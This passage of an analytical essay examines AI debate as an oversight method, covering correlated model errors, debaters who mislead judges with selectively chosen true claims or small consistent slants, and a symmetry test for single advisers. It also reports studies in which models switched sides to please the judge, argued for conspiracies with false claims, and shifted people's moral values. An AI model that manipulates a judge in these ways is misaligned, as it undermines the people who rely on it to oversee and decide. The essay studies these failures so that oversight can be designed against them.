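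More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. After controlling for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often by only about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Choosing a rival from another company would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

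Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

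If each model is wrong 8% of the time, these figures imply that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 62% of the time. In Goldman's formula for agreement between experts, the second model's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if the errors were independent.

The correlation among leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did, so difficult questions seem to explain little of this overlap. The correlation was also about as high between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

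Models' errors also overlap in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

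Models do not always share errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although the errors of a group of other models correlated at 0.90. Two models may therefore be fairly independent on one kind of task but not on another.

### Choosing a rival that errs differently

It makes more sense to choose a rival adviser because its errors differ than because another company made it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, a checking model from another family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. A Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage raised accuracy by 10 points when the two stages'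 errors were least alike, and by 3 points when they were most alike. This comparison covered only six arrangements, so the pattern is tentative.

Comparing errors requires an answer key, which organisers won't have for the questions they most want to settle. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that doesn't need one. They gave 38 models open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the patterns in each pair's answers were. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. The least similar pairs still shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. They have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar pairs improves a system's results.

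Organisers could also pair a leading model with a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a weak debater may lose even when it is defending the truth. Repeating each debate with the sides swapped would show which wins were due to skill, but it would not help the weaker model find a subtle flaw.

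Debate does have one advantage over voting, because a lone model with the right answer would be outvoted but could win a debate by showing why the others are wrong, provided that it takes part and the judge understands its argument. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

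Discussion among models that are trying to agree can make shared errors worse. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 such discussions that failed. In 65%, the models reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in another 17%, one model gave the right answer but the final step didn't select it. Opposed rewards would remove the pressure to agree, but a debater still won't attack an assumption that it believes is true and expects the judge to accept.

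### A fracture that both debaters miss

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases with medical images, which doctors had chosen because they were likely to mislead. All seven systems failed 11 of them. On one hip image, all seven missed the same second fracture. Cases this hard can't show how often shared errors happen in ordinary practice, but they show that seven systems can all make the same mistake. The wrong answers were also fluent and expressed no uncertainty, so a judge would have had no warning.

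Suppose that 1,000 patients have an obvious, healed hip fracture, and 200 of them also have a faint second fracture that makes walking unsafe. Alice misses 10% of the second fractures, so she wrongly says that 20 patients can walk. Bob is equally good at reading the images and gains by proving her wrong, but he catches fewer of her errors the more their misses overlap.

| Bob's chance of missing a fracture that Alice missed | Alice's errors that Bob catches | Errors that remain |
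|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 18 | 2 |
| 60% (similar to the overlap Hossain and colleagues found) | 8 | 12 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 0 | 20 |

In the middle row, debate still prevents 8 dangerous answers, but a judge could easily expect it to prevent more. Alice has already caught the fractures that are easy to see, and Bob will miss 60% of those she missed, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 in favour of her answer. A judge who knew only that Bob finds 90% of all second fractures would put the ratio at 10. In the 12 remaining cases, the two may argue about the patient's age and the healed fracture, and the judge will hear nothing about the second one.

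If the debaters were assigned sides, Alice might have to say that a patient can walk even when she has seen the fracture. Her knowledge wouldn't help the judge, because only Bob would gain by revealing the fracture. The judge would therefore depend on what Bob can see.

### True claims chosen for another purpose

Even if the debaters find every relevant fact and the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish getting an honest answer from making the whole exchange safe. A debater can often win with any of several sets of true claims, and can choose the set that also serves another goal.

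In one example, a debater named Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. An inspection found 40 serious faults, 20 from poor maintenance and 20 from bad design, and any five of them would prove the bridge unsafe. Alice presents five maintenance faults. All of them are real, and the verdict is correct.

If the judge thinks these five faults are typical, they look like strong evidence against the maintenance firm, because five faults picked at random would all be maintenance faults only about 2% of the time. But Alice could have found five such faults even if the design had caused most of the damage, so her choice of examples is no evidence about the main cause. Bob could present the design faults, but that won't help him win a debate about whether the bridge is safe. The theorems about rivals who disclose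 everything assume that the rivals are opposed over the decision, and Alice and Bob are not opposed over who is to blame.

Holland and colleagues cite other work in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims. Their analysis uses the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice states how likely a person is to accept each step of an argument. Her figures can't be exact, so the rules let Bob win only if one of them is too far off.

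Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and Alice shifts every figure by 1 point in the direction that makes maintenance look worse. No single figure is wrong enough for Bob to challenge, and the verdict hardly changes. But the shifts all point the same way, so over hundreds of steps they can give the judge a lot of information about a question nobody asked.

To prevent this, Holland and colleagues would also let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent errors. Honest errors mostly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but a constant slant remains in the average. Averaging over a longer period lets Bob prove a smaller slant. Over 100 steps, he could prove a slant about a tenth as large as the error he needs to challenge a single figure. The judge has to check more figures for this kind of challenge, but the debaters do no more work at each step. Holland and colleagues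 show that this defeats the strategy they studied, but do not claim that it stops debaters from conveying other information.

Their remedy works because each of Alice's figures can be compared with how likely people actually are to accept the step. But there is no correct answer to which five of the 40 faults she should mention. The organisers could hold a separate debate about who is to blame, in which Bob would gain by presenting the design faults. But they would first have to notice that the judge had formed an opinion on a question nobody had debated.

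## Asking one adviser to argue every side

Arranging a debate takes some trouble, and two copies of one model share many blind spots. A person could instead ask a single adviser to write the best case for each answer. The judge would still hear both sides, but nobody would gain by showing that either case was weak.

### What each arrangement gives the judge

Suppose a museum wants to know whether a portrait is by a certain seventeenth-century painter. A sales record from 1720 lists a similar portrait, but the white paint in one corner contains titanium, which painters did not use until the twentieth century. The museum can get advice in three ways.

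| Arrangement | What the judge reads | What each author gains |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewarded opponents | A case for each answer, plus each side's attacks on the other | A win, by strengthening its own case or exposing a flaw in the other |
| Two separate cases | A case for each answer, written without sight of the other | A win, but only by strengthening its own case |
| One adviser writing both | A case for each answer from one author | Nothing that depends on which case wins |

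In a debate, the side defending the portrait might say that a restorer repainted the corner. Its opponent would gain by asking whether there is also titanium elsewhere on the canvas. With two separate cases, the sceptical advocate still has a reason to mention the titanium, but can't reply to the story about the restorer. Even so, Arnesen and colleagues' judge got most of debate's advantage over consultancy from two separate cases.

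An adviser that writes both cases has no such reason to mention the titanium. If the museum pays $100 for the winning case, the adviser earns $100 whatever it writes. Google DeepMind's training experiment also used one model for both roles, but rewarded each role separately. So the number of models matters less than whether each side has its own reward.

Using one author for both cases has advantages. Neither case can win just because its debater was more skilful, and the author has no reason to make an honest opponent look evasive. The author can also list the facts that both cases accept. A helpful adviser will mention the titanium without being rewarded for it, but the museum is then relying on the adviser's goodwill, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

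### The symmetry test

A judge can test an adviser by asking it to argue both for and against a claim. If the two arguments are equally persuasive, the judge should discount both, because one of them supports a falsehood and the adviser made it just as persuasive.

The judge should compare how much each case changes the odds. Suppose two people each give the portrait a 30% chance of being genuine. One reads only the case in favour and rises to 56%, and the other reads only the case against and falls to 12.5%. The first moved by 26 points and the second by less than 18, but each case changed the odds by a factor of three, in opposite directions. Under the test, both readers should return to 30%. The test needs two readers, or two groups, because nobody can read the second case as if they had never seen the first.

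In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4o without a rule of accuracy was about equally persuasive on either side. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a conspiracy and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. People could not have relied on their impressions to decide which side to trust. With the unguarded version of the model, they rated the arguments for conspiracies higher on average (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against) and thought the model about equally unbiased in both roles.

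However, a fact-check rated 22.8% of ordinary GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracies as false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. A judge who applies the symmetry test should therefore ignore how convincing each case felt, but still check any claims that can be checked.

People don't seem to apply this discount without prompting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed five reasoning questions with a model that was either always right or always wrong in the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. When nobody knows the right answer, the symmetry test is a rough substitute for feedback, since it still shows a judge that an adviser can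 mislead them.

### What the test misses

An adviser can pass the test by arguing one side less well. Suppose it earns a commission if the museum buys the portrait. Its case in favour multiplies a reader's odds by six. Its case against criticises the brushwork but omits the titanium, and only halves the odds. Because the movements are not symmetrical, the test doesn't flag the adviser, and a reader who combines them goes from 30% to 56%. The reader can't tell whether the case against is weak because the portrait is genuine or because the adviser held back.

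The museum could offer a second adviser a reward for improving the weaker case, but that reintroduces an opponent. It could also look for a pattern of bias across questions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI evaluator to compare an assistant's answers to the same kind of request about a left-wing topic and a right-wing one. The evaluator scores the difference from 0 to 2, with 1 for a slant that takes careful reading to notice. The museum could likewise ask about a similar portrait that the adviser has no financial stake in selling. Comparing the answers might reveal the commission's influence, but only if the two portraits are similar enough.

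The test can also make a judge discard good evidence, because some true claims are easy to attack. Suppose the portrait is genuine and a restorer repainted the corner in 1950. To argue against the portrait, the adviser needs only one sentence about a pigment the painter couldn't have had. To argue for it, the adviser has to explain the restoration, produce the invoice and report on the paint in the rest of the canvas. If both cases move readers equally, the test sends them back to 30%, although the invoice and the paint report might settle the question for anyone who checked them. If the case against moves readers further, the test will favour the wrong answer.

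Comparing an adviser's arguments for each side is more informative if both must be accurate. When Costello and colleagues required GPT-4o to be accurate, it moved people less than half as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. The difference then depended more on the evidence available to each side. However, an adviser can still follow such a rule without mentioning the titanium.

### Critics appointed to disagree

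People appointed critics long before they had AI advisers. From 1587 until 1983, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. Management researchers later tested the practice in experiments on business decisions.

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case in one of three ways. Under devil's advocacy, some members criticised a plan that others had proposed. Under dialectical inquiry, some members produced a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups worked towards consensus. Expert raters gave the consensus groups lower marks for their recommendations and assumptions than either of the other two kinds of group. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and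 were keener to keep working together.

Appointed disagreement seems to help groups use what their members know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their own best member, while consensus groups did not.

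The drop in satisfaction may depend on the task. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. This time, people were more satisfied with the two methods that involved conflict. Groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko treat as a sign of long-term planning. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, and each method had only two groups of managers.

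Unlike the business cases, a hidden-profile task has a known correct answer. Each group member holds a different piece of information, and the group can identify the best option only by combining the pieces. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict.

An AI system can play devil's advocate without knowing the answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hidden-profile hiring task. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued as devil's advocate. When it wrote to the whole group, members disclosed significantly more information about the best candidate than members of groups without a model did. The experiment did not separate the effect of the criticism from that of the summaries and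 encouragement.

These results support asking an adviser for both sides instead of a single recommendation. But they compare appointed criticism only with consensus or free discussion, so they don't show that it works as well as criticism from a real opponent.

### Sincere dissent and role-play

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared appointed critics with people who sincerely disagreed. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. They read scripted messages in which two other members agreed with them. The third member either agreed too, sincerely argued for a much larger sum, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

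Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position. Both critics made identical arguments, so the difference came from what participants believed about the person making them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some participants knew the advocate agreed with the assigned position, others knew the advocate disagreed with it, and the rest didn't know either way. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position had no significant effect.

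That last result is a problem for a both-sides brief, because telling readers that the adviser really holds one of the views may not make them take its arguments more seriously if it wrote them on request. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they know they can't change his or her mind. The same problem could affect debates with assigned sides, whose debaters are also playing a part. However, both experiments measured how people thought and what solutions they proposed, not how often they reached a correct answer, and all the critics were presented as human.

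An appointed critic may work better when some real disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three decided how to divide money between two options. Some groups had members who preferred different options, and some had a devil's advocate. Groups with both were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. Discussing a both-sides brief with someone who disagrees might help a judge learn more from it.

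### Models that argue against their own view

A language model may also argue differently when it defends a view it doesn't hold. To test this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently, and treated each model's usual answer as its belief. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, and each argued both for and against its belief.

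All four models won more often when they defended what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the judge's own opinion often decided the result. The judge picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, which suggests this happened. If it shared the debaters' opinions, their preferred answers would have won even if they had argued equally well for both sides. Shared opinions seem likely on questions such as whether judges should accept bribes. The questions also had no answer key, so the experiment can't show that the winning side was right.

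A second test gave the opposite result. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own belief, it usually rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems.

The two findings suggest different ways a both-sides brief could mislead. If models really are more persuasive when they defend their beliefs, the brief will lean towards the adviser's own view, and that lean may count as evidence under the symmetry test. A judge who picks the better-written case may favour the answer the adviser thinks is wrong.

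The order of the cases matters too. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker would have won about 145 of the 290 debates between each pair of models if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more. An adviser that writes its cases one after the other gives the later case the same advantage, because it can use the later case to rebut the earlier one but not the reverse. The judge could request each case in a separate session and randomise the reading order. In their later experiments with human judges, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time to avoid this bias.

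### Whether the choice of side is evidence

In open debate, the debater chooses its side, and the judge might learn something from that choice. If an adviser picks the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a prior of 30% for that answer to 63%. The judge loses this information when sides are assigned.

But the adviser's choice of side is informative only if the adviser isn't trying to please the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely chose a side they didn't believe. If an adviser always sides with the judge, its choice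 is equally likely whichever side is right, so the ratio is 1.

The museum should therefore ask for the adviser's own answer before revealing what the museum thinks, and request the two cases separately. Even then, an adviser trained to win will choose the side it expects to win with, so its choice is evidence only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. If the adviser is paid by commission, its answer isn't evidence, because it will call every portrait genuine.

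The museum must also avoid counting the adviser's opinion twice. If the adviser thinks the portrait is genuine and argues that side better as a result, its stated answer and the strength of its case both come from the same belief. Suppose each would have a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself. Multiplying the two ratios would raise a 30% prior to 87%, but if the stronger case reflects only the adviser's belief, the museum should apply only one of them, which gives 63%.

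## Why moral questions are harder to settle by debate

The museum could settle the argument about the white paint by sending a sample to a laboratory. Suppose it also learns that the portrait's last private owners sold it cheaply in 1938 while fleeing persecution, and asks its advisers whether it ought to give the painting to the owners' grandchildren. No laboratory can answer that question, so the judge may have nothing to check at the end of the debate, and researchers have no answer key for scoring the verdict. The arguments may also change the values the judge uses to decide, and hearing them in a different order might have led to a different verdict.

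### Where a moral dispute ends

Alice argues for returning the portrait and breaks her case into sub-claims:

- The family sold it under threat.
- A sale under threat leaves the seller with a claim to the painting.
- That claim passes to the seller's grandchildren.
- Nothing else, such as the public's interest in seeing the portrait, outweighs the claim.

If Bob contests the first sub-claim, the dispute may narrow to the date on a letter, which the judge can read. But suppose he contests the third. Alice says that if the owner of a stolen watch dies, the thief should give it to the owner's children. Bob says that if such claims never lapsed, much of the world's land would have to change hands. The judge finds both arguments convincing, but they support opposite verdicts.

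When the debate about city spending reached a single invoice, the judge could check whether it matched Alice's figure. Here the judge can consult only what philosophers call intuitions, meaning their reactions to the two examples. These show what the judge finds plausible, but the debaters may disagree about whether they also show what is right.

In the Prindle Institute's *Is Academic Philosophy Pointless?*, a former academic philosopher recalls students who could not choose between opposite positions after reading brilliant arguments for each and brilliant critiques of every argument. Scott Alexander had the same trouble with theories of ancient history. He could side with the archaeologists, but on many moral questions the experts disagree with one another.

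Supporters of debate can reply that factual disputes also end in human judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a shadow on an image is a fracture. People also tend to agree more about simple cases, such as the stolen watch, than about general theories, so narrowing a moral dispute to simple cases should still help. That seems right when the cases all favour one side. But a judge with conflicting intuitions has no equivalent of the better scan a doctor can order when two images conflict.

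### Parfit's mere addition argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised an argument comparing populations of different sizes. Each step looks acceptable, but the conclusion does not. The numbers in this version are invented, and a life rated 0 is no better than no life.

| Population | Who is in it | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion, plus 10 billion others | 100 and 50 |
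| B | 20 billion people | 80 |
| Z, after 21 rounds | About 21 quadrillion people | 0.9 |

Suppose Alice has to defend the claim that Z is better than A:

1. A+ is at least as good as A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, it is reasonable to hold that extra worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse.
2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher average quality of life (80 instead of 75) and no inequality.
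3. B is therefore better than A.
4. The same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population and lowers the quality of life by a fifth, so after 21 rounds Alice reaches Z.

In *Overpopulation and the quality of life*, Parfit (2004) uses the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with a very high quality of life. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that this is a problem for anyone who thinks we have some obligation to make the world better, not only for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce.

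Bob is sure that Z is worse than A, and the judge probably agrees. But to win he has to name a false step. If he attacks the first, Alice asks whom the extra people harm by existing. If he attacks the second, he has to defend a lower average and more inequality. If he attacks the third, he has to say that B is no better than A, even though B is better than A+ and A+ is at least as good as A. A judge who looks at only one small claim may side with Alice whichever step Bob attacks.

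Bob could instead propose that the best population is the one with the highest average quality of life. Alice would reply that in a world where everyone is in agony, this principle favours creating more people in slightly milder agony, because they would raise the average. Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2006), in *The repugnant conclusion*, report that it has been surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids Parfit's conclusion without implying something equally counterintuitive.

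Bob was in a similar position when he knew that the 600-digit number *N* was not prime but couldn't find a factor. But anyone who learned the factors of *N* could show the judge which of Alice's claims was false. Philosophers have known Parfit's argument since 1984 and still disagree about whether it fails and, if so, where. Larry Temkin questions the assumption behind the third step, that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Parfit suggested that losing the best things in life might be a change for the worse even if it brought people a greater total benefit, which would make the second step fail in some round. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that we should accept the conclusion.

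Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* presents the paradox as a clash between four claims. Three support Alice's steps, and the fourth is that A is better than Z. Since the four can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. A judge who is 95% sure of each has only 20 percentage points of doubt in total and needs at least 80 more. Alice can prove that the judge's total doubt is too low, but neither debater can show which claims the judge should doubt more.

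### Moral arguments that depend on every step

Alice's argument depends on all 42 comparisons in the 21 rounds. Bob could therefore win under Li and colleagues' rule against arguments that a few errors would overturn, even without finding a false step. The rule would keep the judge from accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would also keep the judge from accepting a sound argument with 42 necessary steps.

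Alice could also get around the rule by rewriting her argument. She could replace the 42 comparisons with two general principles, one about adding people and one about sharing well-being more equally, plus the assumption that "better than" is transitive. Her argument would then have only three premises, so if any were false, checking one at random would find a false premise at least a third of the time. But the judge would have to decide whether each principle holds for every possible population, which is much harder than judging one comparison.

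Short moral arguments can pass the rule even if they need every premise. An example is the argument that kicking a dog for fun is wrong because it causes severe pain, and causing severe pain for fun is wrong. It is harder for a claim that a plan respects everybody's rights to pass. If Alice says that a plan affecting 1,000 people violates nobody's rights, one mistake makes her claim false, whereas she can be wrong about several people and still be right that the plan does much more good than harm overall. The rule would therefore not be neutral between moral theories, because it would make it easier to defend a plan by adding up its benefits than by showing that it wrongs nobody.

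A debater could avoid relying on one fragile argument by offering several independent ones. To argue against cruelty to animals, she might appeal to their pain, to the effect of cruelty on the person who commits it, and to religious teachings. But a judge's reactions to all three may come from the same upbringing, in which case those reactions could all be wrong together.

The rule would do less damage if people treated a claim that failed it as unproven instead of false. They would still exclude some sound moral reasoning, but they would not call its conclusion wrong. But the museum still has to decide what to do with the portrait. If it keeps the portrait whenever a claim is unproven, the grandchildren will lose even if their argument is sound.

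### Debate without an answer key

Researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy and to notice when training has gone wrong, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiment when there was no critic. UK AISI's safety case assumes "good human input", meaning that human judges, or models simulating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face. It covers AI research tasks and excludes questions that involve value judgements.

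Without an answer key, agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. Suppose debates increase the share of judges who would return the portrait from 60% to 90%. The debates have made judges much more accurate if returning it is right and much less accurate if it is wrong, but the agreement figures would be the same in both cases.

Researchers also can't tell which influences on a moral verdict are biases. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate 131 dilemmas about relationships while playing characters who differed in age, class, politics and personality. The characters affected the results, and politics and personality had the strongest influence. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, as factual questions can, to show whether a character introduced a bias or corrected one.

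If researchers tested debate on moral questions that people have already settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, judges would know the answers before the debate, so a high score would reveal little about how they handle contested questions. Researchers could also compare judges with expert teams that have more time, as Irving suggested in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), but on moral questions they would need a reason to think the extra time brings the experts closer to the right answer.

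Organisers can still look for inconsistent verdicts. If a judge returns a portrait to one family but not to another in what seems to be the same position, at least one verdict is wrong unless the judge can point to a relevant difference. Consistent verdicts are weaker evidence that the judge is right, because a judge can apply a bad principle consistently.

Judges might also reject good moral reasoning because it surprises them. A podcast from the research organisation Forethought discusses whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, and whether selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Many judges in 1700 would probably have found the abolition of slavery strange, and training debaters to please those judges would have discouraged them from proposing it.

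### When the arguments change the judge's values

Factual arguments change what the judge believes about the portrait, but moral arguments can also change what the judge cares about. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* by having people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. A harmful act produced the better outcome in only half the dilemmas, which let the researchers estimate separately how strongly each person favoured following rules and producing good outcomes.

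Each version strengthened the outlook it argued from. In the first experiment, with 124 people, the two groups differed afterwards by about 0.9 standard deviations in how much they favoured rules and 1.0 in how much they favoured outcomes. Two weeks later, with no further conversations, the differences were 0.5 and 0.7. Lyu and colleagues describe the decline as slight, although the difference on rules had shrunk by about two-fifths. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

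The second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for effects on political views. After judging the dilemmas, alone or with one of the two versions, participants considered 11 proposed policies that the discussions had not covered. The rule-based version made people more inclined to follow rules, and a statistical analysis linked this change to less willingness to vote for any of the 11. These ranged from legal abortion to mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions, so the effect did not simply favour the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more reluctant to endorse any change that might violate a moral rule. The version that reasoned from consequences had no comparable effect.

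Lyu and colleagues did not have two advisers argue with each other in these experiments. The two versions pushed people in opposite directions, so a debate between them might have left people roughly where they started.

If a debate changes the judge's values, it is unclear how to score the verdict. Suppose the judge first cares mainly about public access and would keep the portrait, but after the debate cares more about the family's loss and returns it. The verdict is wrong by the judge's old values and right by the new ones. If researchers used the new values, they would count a debate that brainwashed the judge as a success, but if they used the old ones, they would count all moral learning as error.

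People often want argument to change their values. Someone who has never thought about what refugees lose may be grateful to a debater who made them care. The important question is whether the debate improved the judge's values or manipulated the judge into new ones. An opponent can help prevent manipulation, because if Alice relies on flattery or fear, her opponent Bob gains by pointing it out. But he could also respond with more effective manipulation.

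### Truthful answers about values

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that even if debate made an AI system truthful about checkable matters, it might not answer moral questions truthfully. His reason is that nobody has a suitable reward signal for training it to do so. He therefore rejects the argument of people who hope they could simply ask such a system what they ought to do. Supporters can still defend the narrower claim that debate will reach any conclusion that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would.

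Michael describes two gaps that such a signal would have to bridge. Suppose the museum's director asks for a fair settlement. Her words may not convey what she has in mind, which he calls the specification gap. She could narrow it by judging the proposed settlements herself. But what she has in mind may also differ from what she would want after careful reflection, which he calls the idealization gap. She can't consult an ideal version of herself, and Michael says researchers have no idea how to bridge this gap.

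Judges with different values also need different debaters. On factual questions, people can agree on reasonable standards of evidence, so the same debaters might serve everyone. But on a moral question, debaters need to know what the judge values to choose relevant arguments. Debaters trained with directors who cared mostly about public access might not know what to say to a director who cares about family history.

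Michael proposes an experiment in which people state what they want, reflect on it with an AI system's help and then revise their statement. If the reflection worked, they should say that they now understand much better what they wanted. He admits that someone could manipulate them into saying this. Researchers would have to work out when people judge their own progress reliably and use the process only then.

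### The order of the arguments

If arguments were only evidence of fixed strength, their order would not matter. If one argument triples the odds and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high in either order. But an argument that changes the judge's values can change the strength of the arguments that follow. A judge who first hears about the family's escape may come to think that no public benefit can outweigh their claim, while one who first hears how many schoolchildren visit the portrait may treat the claim as one interest among many.

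A judge who follows Parfit's steps in order may accept that A+ is at least as good as A before seeing where the argument leads. A judge who hears about Z first has a reason to reject that step. Rocché quotes Parfit as saying that to avoid the paradox we must reach our belief about A+ "without considering the rest of the argument". By that standard, the second judge hasn't avoided the paradox. Yet Beth Barnes had good reason to distrust a physics argument about water pipes because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. Physicists have repeatedly tested the principle that rules out such machines, whereas a judge's confidence that Z is worse than A rests on intuition.

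AI models' moral verdicts can depend heavily on which model answers first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked models to assign blame in the 1,000 everyday disputes that had most divided commenters on an online forum. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the disputes, and GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict on only 3%. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 answered first, but nearly 90% of the time if Claude did, apparently because GPT-4.1 tended to follow Claude's verdict.

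These models were working together to find the correct verdict and had no judge to persuade, so the results may not apply to debates between opponents. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also point out that newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

There is less evidence about people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants considered counterarguments from a language model on two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The order of the two versions had no significant effect on whether participants changed their minds. But a judge may be more sensitive to the order of arguments about a single question than to the order of two dilemmas.

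Organisers can test for order effects by presenting the same arguments to different judges in different orders. If nearly all the judges agree, the order probably didn't decide the verdict. Otherwise, the organisers can report that the result depends on the order. Ten arguments can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so the organisers could test only a sample, and a skilled debater might find a persuasive order that the sample missed.

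### What a moral verdict could be evidence of

The likelihood ratio of a moral verdict depends on what it means for the moral claim to be true. That is a question for metaethics, the study of the nature of moral claims. The table shows three possible answers.

| View | What would make it true that the museum should return the portrait | What a verdict could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts are independent of us | A fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | That fact, if judges' intuitions are connected to it |
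| Moral truth is what we would conclude on ideal reflection | Our reaching that conclusion after ideal reflection | Where reflection would lead |
| There are no moral facts | Nothing | The facts of the case and the judge's own attitudes |

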